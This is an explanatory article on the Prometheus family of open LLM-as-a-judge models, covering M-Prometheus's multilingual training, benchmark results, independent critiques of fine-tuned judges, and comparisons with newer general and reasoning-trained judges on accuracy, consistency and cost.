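Prometheus and Prometheus 2 were trained on English data. M-Prometheus, released in April 2025, grades answers in more than 20 languages. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built it mainly at the translation company Unbabel and at universities in Lisbon, working with researchers at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon, including Seungone Kim. It comes in sizes of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all based on Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

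The training set has about 480,000 items, of which 300,000 are Prometheus 2's English data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another 100,000 in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, and 80,000 graded translations. About half the new items have no reference answer, so that the model also learns to work without one. The rubrics and feedback are in English.

The next table shows how often each judge chose the better of two answers on three benchmarks. RewardBench is in English, M-RewardBench is a translation of it into 23 languages, and native speakers wrote most of MM-Eval. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of literary translations correlated with a human ranking.

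| Judge | RewardBench | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | Literary translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 74.1% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 0.319 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained as a judge | 82.4% | 80.8% | 68.2% | 0.311 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 76.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 0.435 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7% | 79.5% | 77.3% | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 85.8% | 71.9% | 0.394 |

M-Prometheus 14B beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general model at the time, on MM-Eval and literary translation. On the other two benchmarks, it did slightly worse than the Qwen model it started from. The starting model mattered a lot. When Pombal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same English data, Qwen scored nearly 14 points higher on M-RewardBench.

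The M-Prometheus team also tested whether judges could improve another model's answers. A small Qwen model wrote 30 answers to each question in French, Chinese and Hindi, and the judge picked the one it scored highest. The answers picked by M-Prometheus 7B had an expected win rate of 66.4% against the small model's ordinary answers, compared with 55.9% for those picked by Qwen2.5 7B without training as a judge.

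A cheaper way to build a multilingual judge is to translate English training data, as the developers of Hercule, an earlier evaluator, did with the Feedback Collection. Pombal and colleagues compared adding translated data with adding data written directly in French, Portuguese and Chinese. On MM-Eval, the native data gave 64.8%, the translated data 62.8% and English data alone 64.6%. On literary translation, the correlations were 0.316, 0.222 and 0.284 respectively. Adding translated data therefore gave worse results than using English data alone on both tests. Translated data did better only on M-RewardBench (78.2% against 76.9%), which is itself a translation.

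However, part of the difference may come from the quality of the models that wrote the data, because Claude wrote the native data and GPT-4 wrote the English originals of the translated data.

### Who uses the models

M-Prometheus appears to be the newest Prometheus model as of December 2026, and researchers still use the family. The project's main GitHub repository, run by prometheus-eval, had 796 stars (user bookmarks) in late 2024. LangCheck, a software library for evaluating language models, has built-in support for Prometheus 2 on English text. The evaluator in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses both of Prometheus 2's formats. It compares two answers in both orders and, if the verdicts conflict, scores each answer separately.

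Other teams have adopted the Prometheus method without the model. India's BharatGen project graded its Hindi and English model with the Prometheus software but used GPT-3.5 as the judge, as Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues report in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025). *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) uses the name "Prometheus" for a prompt that supplies a rubric and a reference translation and asks for scores from 1 to 5. Prometheus is less suited to grading AI agents because, as Verma, Saha and colleagues point out in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Prometheus 2 targets the quality of text, not whether an agent called the right software tools.

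Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, used M-Prometheus 14B to mark answers in six languages as right or wrong. In a sample checked by hand, it agreed with the human reviewers on 80.3% of the answers. It was somewhat too strict on free-text questions, but on multiple-choice questions it marked 66.0% of the answers correct, compared with 37.9% for the reviewers. The researchers therefore scored the multiple-choice questions by matching the chosen letter to the answer key. With M-Prometheus's marks, models would have seemed only 3.8 percentage points less accurate on questions in Hindi than in English, but the gap was 19.8 points when scored with the answer key.

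## What independent tests found, and the dispute over language models as evaluators

The developers of Prometheus ran most of its early tests themselves. In 2024, Huang, Qu and colleagues from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese search company Baidu independently tested Prometheus and three other fine-tuned open judges on one another's test sets. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* concluded that such a judge works well on material like its training data but can't replace GPT-4 in general.

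### Four judges on one another's tests

The other judges were JudgeLM and PandaLM, which compare pairs of answers, and Auto-J, which compares pairs and scores single answers. The percentages in the table show how often a judge's verdict matched the test's label. The last column gives the correlation between a judge's scores and the target scores in Feedback Bench.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Feedback Bench, new rubrics |
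|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.39% | 68.17% | 45.3% | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.44% | 68.97% | 40.0% | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.79% | 72.17% | 53.6% | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B, both answers in one prompt | 24.58% | 29.03% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus 13B, each answer separately | 54.24% | 45.25% | 47.8% | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.57% | 64.36% | 42.7% | 0.563 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.24% | 75.78% | 56.9% | 0.743 |

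Prometheus's 24.58% is a poor measure of its judgment because Huang and colleagues gave it two answers in one prompt and asked for two scores, a format absent from its training. When it scored each answer separately, it reached 54.24%, which is a fairer figure but still far below GPT-4's 84.24%. GPT-4 had an advantage on that test because it had written the labels, but it also beat Prometheus by 30 percentage points on PandaLM's test, where people wrote the labels.

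The prompts that Huang and colleagues published for Prometheus also contain no reference answer, although the one for multi-turn chats tells Prometheus that it will receive one. Prometheus depends heavily on reference answers, so these results show how it performs without its most important aid. Many users would also have no reference answers. On Feedback Bench, however, Prometheus scored 0.869, so close to the developers' 0.860 that Huang and colleagues probably did supply reference answers there.

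### Polished wrong answers

Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, a test that pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that does not. In its four adversarial sets, the worse answer looks better, for example by being longer or more fluent. Prometheus 7B chose correctly on 53.0% of the ordinary pairs but only 17.4% to 32.6% of the adversarial ones. GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 64.2% to 76.6% of the adversarial ones.

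These tests again disadvantaged Prometheus by putting both answers in one prompt. But the ordinary pairs used the same format, so it can't easily explain the drop, and surface polish probably did mislead the model. Huang and colleagues are too harsh on Prometheus when they describe the fine-tuned judges' results as worse than random guessing, because Prometheus can give both answers the same score, and a tie is not a preference for the wrong answer.

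They then tested whether Prometheus could judge one named aspect. It classified 47.9% of question-answering items correctly with a factuality rubric and 48.9% with its general prompt. Its accuracy on toxic chat messages was 77.1% with a toxicity rubric and 81.2% without one. GPT-4 scored 72.5% on the factuality test and 94.5% on the toxicity test.

Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that Prometheus had stopped following instructions, which would be a serious fault in a model built to apply rubrics. Another possible explanation for the factuality result is that a small model without a reference answer may lack the knowledge to identify false claims, whatever rubric it is given. This explanation is weaker for toxicity, because recognizing an insult takes little outside knowledge.

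### Whether a fine-tuned judge is only a classifier

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a language model on one task with one prompt template turns it into a classifier, which sorts its input into fixed categories using patterns from its training data. If so, the model's ability to write and reason should add little to its scores.

To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna 7B, a chat model that wrote out its judgments. The second was the same model with a new output layer that produced only a verdict or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that labels text but does not write it. On Feedback Bench's new rubrics, the three models reached correlations of 0.815, 0.831 and 0.813, not far below Prometheus's 0.869. DeBERTa reached its score even though it could read only 512 tokens at a time, probably too few for many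 of the items.

The target-score labels explain part of this, since even a small model could learn to recognize responses that GPT-4 deliberately wrote to merit a score of 2. A defender of Prometheus might reply that GPT-4 sometimes missed its target score and that the trained judges detected this.

The published correlations allow a rough check. If two graders have nothing in common except the label, the correlation between them should be about the product of their correlations with the label. For Vicuna and DeBERTa, that product is 0.815 × 0.813 = 0.66, but the actual correlation was 0.954, so they departed from the labels in the same ways. For DeBERTa and GPT-4, the product is 0.813 × 0.743 = 0.60, close to the actual 0.623, so GPT-4 shared almost none of those departures. It should have shared them if the trained models were catching its missed targets. This supports the view that the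 trained models learned something peculiar to the dataset.

The developers had found that Prometheus reached only 0.673 on the new rubrics when trained without written feedback. Huang and colleagues' two models that wrote no feedback did much better. A judge therefore doesn't need to write out its reasons to score well on this test, although a user who wants to know why an answer earned a 2 still needs those reasons.

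Results on the other datasets are mixed. DeBERTa beat the released PandaLM on PandaLM's test (72.27% vs. 68.97%) but scored far below Auto-J on Auto-J's (31.7% vs. 53.6%), possibly because many of those texts exceeded DeBERTa's length limit. Huang and colleagues also claim that fine-tuned judges gain nothing from better prompts, but they did not test this on Prometheus.

They still call fine-tuned judges highly effective when the material matches their training, and propose using them together with GPT-4. The fine-tuned judge grades everything, and GPT-4 regrades the half on which the judge's word probabilities show the least confidence. With JudgeLM as the fine-tuned judge, this raised the average result on four tests from 69.68 to 77.51, at half the API cost of using GPT-4 alone, which scored 78.92.

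Prometheus 2, released two months after the first version of this study, addresses the complaint about format because it was trained on pairs of answers as well as single answers. The objection about the labels still applies, since the model was trained on the same GPT-4-written answers. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes Prometheus 2 as the one comparatively flexible specialized judge because it accepts custom criteria, but the paper's experiments still supported the hypothesis that most specialized models are too limited for general judging.

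### Prometheus 2 on questions with a right answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, tested Prometheus 2 on pairs of answers in which only one is objectively correct. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, math and programming. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so style and length offered few clues about which was correct.

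Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. It passed if it chose the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. A judge that picked an answer at random each time would pass 25% of the time, and one that picked at random once and then chose the same answer again would pass 50%. A judge that always picked whichever answer appeared first would score zero.

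| Judge | Passed | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.86% | 52.29% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.29% | 40.00% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B, trained further on BiGGen Bench | 39.43% | 43.71% |
| Skywork 70B, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 57.43% | 18.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 40.86% | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.57% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 73.14% | – |
| o3-mini (high), prompted | 80.86% | – |

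All three Prometheus 2 models score below the 50% random baseline that Tan and colleagues use, but above what independent coin flips would score. The 8x7B model passed 141 pairs and contradicted itself on 140. On the other 210 pairs, it was right 67% of the time. Skywork 70B's figure, calculated the same way, is 70%, so most of the gap between the two models comes from inconsistency. A user could run Prometheus 2 in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree, but would lose a large share of the pairs.

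When asked to choose between answers A and B, the models sometimes gave unusable verdicts, such as "10/10", "Neither A nor B" or "3". The version trained further on BiGGen Bench did this in 246 of 700 judgments. Its extra training was on scoring single answers, which may have made it less reliable at choosing between two.

Training had still improved Prometheus 2 7B greatly. Its starting point, Mistral 7B, passed only 7.43% of pairs with a simple prompt because it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments. Llama 3.1 8B was newer and stronger, and it was prompted to write its own answer before judging.

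Writing an answer first matters because the judges' accuracy closely tracked their ability to solve the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.57% of the problems and judged 56.57% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.57% and judged 64.29% correctly. A small judge is therefore likely to fail on hard questions unless somebody gives it the answer.

Specialized training can partly make up for this. A Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly on 62.29% of the pairs. However, it scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its choice, and random guessing would score 50% instead of 25%.

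### Judges that learn to reason

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 several teams used reinforcement learning to train judges that do the same. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and the training rewards it when the verdict is right. Prometheus instead learned by imitating judgments written by GPT-4. *JudgeLRM* (2025), which presents an early judge trained with reinforcement learning, cites the limits of such imitation as its motive.

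*J1* (2025) reports that its judge outperforms both OpenAI's o1-mini and judges trained by imitation. The J1 judge writes its own criteria and reference answer as it reasons, whereas a Prometheus user has to supply both.

*J4R* (2025) reports that judges trained to reason still changed their verdicts on hard items when the answers swapped places, and it proposes a training method that targets this fault.

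Training on other reasoning tasks may make a judge less consistent. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's scores for two answers conflicted with its direct comparison of them. The rate was 29.73% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58.75% for a version of that model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The researchers suspect that training on math weakened the model's ability to judge.

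Larger models also often gave conflicting judgments, 23.32% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B and 27.95% for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the five-point scale, which Prometheus also uses. Two answers of different quality can both get a 3, and if a direct comparison then favors one of them, that counts as a conflict.

Their solution has the judge use a 100-point scale and averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. The averaging also works on a five-point scale. For example, a judge that gives a 3 a probability of 0.62 and a 4 a probability of 0.38 would report a 3, but the weighted average is 3.38. The full method cut Llama 3.1 70B's conflict rate to 14.89%.

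Open judges have an advantage here because their users can always read these probabilities. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that most of the providers in the study did not make them available.

### When a judge may replace people

A correlation with human scores doesn't show whether a judge is good enough to replace people. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the model with at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 examples. The model passes if it is at least as good a choice as recruiting another person, once its lower cost is taken into account. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open models tested, including Llama 3.1. The original Prometheus study used 45 items, slightly fewer than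 this test requires.

Getting the same result when a test is repeated doesn't prove accuracy either. Norman and colleagues tested 21 general models in March and April 2026. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, yet it favored one position in about 69% of its choices. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about judges that run on a user's own computer. Length was a much smaller problem, with no model showing a correlation above 0.011 between an answer's extra length and the verdict.

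Norman and colleagues also recommend Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

On MT Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.511. The researchers attribute the gap to chance. However, if the three verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally likely, 84.9% agreement would give a κ of 0.77. Much of the remaining gap between 0.77 and 0.511 probably comes from ties, which the 84.9% figure excludes. The comparison results for Prometheus 2 also exclude ties and may look better for the same reason.

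An imperfect judge can also rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when researchers correct for a judge's errors but assume it makes the same errors on every model. Here is a made-up case:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really right | 60% | 50% |
| Right answers the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
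| Wrong answers the judge passes | 30% | 60% |
| Share of all answers passed | 66% | 75% |
| Accuracy after correcting with A's error rates | 60% | 75% |

Model B is worse, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so it comes out 15 points ahead even after the correction. M-Prometheus's leniency on multiple-choice questions distorted the comparison between Hindi and English in a similar way. General models also commonly approve wrong answers. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models checked feedback on faulty Python programs. Most of the models almost always agreed with the feedback, whether or not it was correct.

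Shared origins could cause the same kind of distortion. Tan and colleagues point out that judges often favor their own answers. Preference leakage is a related bias toward models that learned from the judge or a close relative of it. Prometheus learned to grade from GPT-4, so it might favor chatbots that learned to write from GPT-4. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues measured this.

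### False alarms in daily use

Judges at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, made the opposite error and failed good answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the company's judges ran 2.5 million evaluations over six months, each checking an output for one kind of fault, such as unsafe advice or false claims. The judges flagged 140,000 failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them.

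When real failures are rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are bad, and a judge catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the good ones. It then flags about 110 answers, of which only 9% are bad.

The company made its rubrics more lenient and chose a judge model for each kind of fault. For most kinds, it counted a failure only when several runs of the same judge agreed. On a set of 2,482 invented test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that identified real faults rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The team had tuned its system on those cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. Prometheus might need similar changes, since human annotators had found its feedback too critical.

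MagicSchool's experience also supports the case for a judge that doesn't change. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the check for factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff spent time confirming that the products had not got worse. MagicSchool still uses only proprietary judges. It considered fine-tuning open models but thought the payoff too uncertain to justify the investment.

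### Whether a general open model is now the better choice

Privacy, fixed versions and low cost are still good reasons to use an open judge. But any downloadable model offers privacy and fixed versions, and general open-weight models are now much better judges than they were in 2023. Norman and colleagues also ran JudgeBench, but scored each judgment separately, so random guessing would get 50%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 85.4%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 86.4%, and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B scored 64.5%.

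By a rough conversion, Prometheus 2 8x7B scores about 60% on the same measure. The conversion counts two correct judgments for each pair the model passed and one for each pair on which it contradicted itself. That score is slightly below that of Qwen 3 8B, which has far fewer parameters, and far below that of gpt-oss-120B. Only the gap with gpt-oss-120B is clear, because the prompts differed and some of Prometheus 2's verdicts were unusable.

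The cost argument for Prometheus has weakened too. In April 2026, gpt-oss-120B cost $0.15 per million input tokens. At 2,000 input tokens per grading, the 16,000 gradings that Kim and colleagues priced at over $2,000 in 2023 would cost about $5, plus a charge for the judge's output. Using the paid service means sending data to an outside company, but a team with suitable hardware could run the model itself.

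Prometheus models need less hardware but are not especially fast for their size. In *BoRP* (2026), M-Prometheus 14B graded 6,200 chat sessions an hour on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 7,300 for a general model of the same size. A method that reads a score from a model's internal state without generating text graded 57,800. Prometheus 2 also applies only one rubric at a time, so Verma and colleagues had to run it four times on each record to get four scores.

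Researchers' choice of judge models reflects the change. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), a study of how judges interpret scoring scales, uses seven general models, four of them open-weight, and no specialized judge.

Specialized judges still appeal to people with a narrow task and private data, though developers can now start from a much better base model. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a judge that grades the psychological safety of chatbots. It runs offline, builds on Google's open model Gemma 4, and uses corrections from psychologists. A study comparing its verdicts with those of several human raters is still to come.
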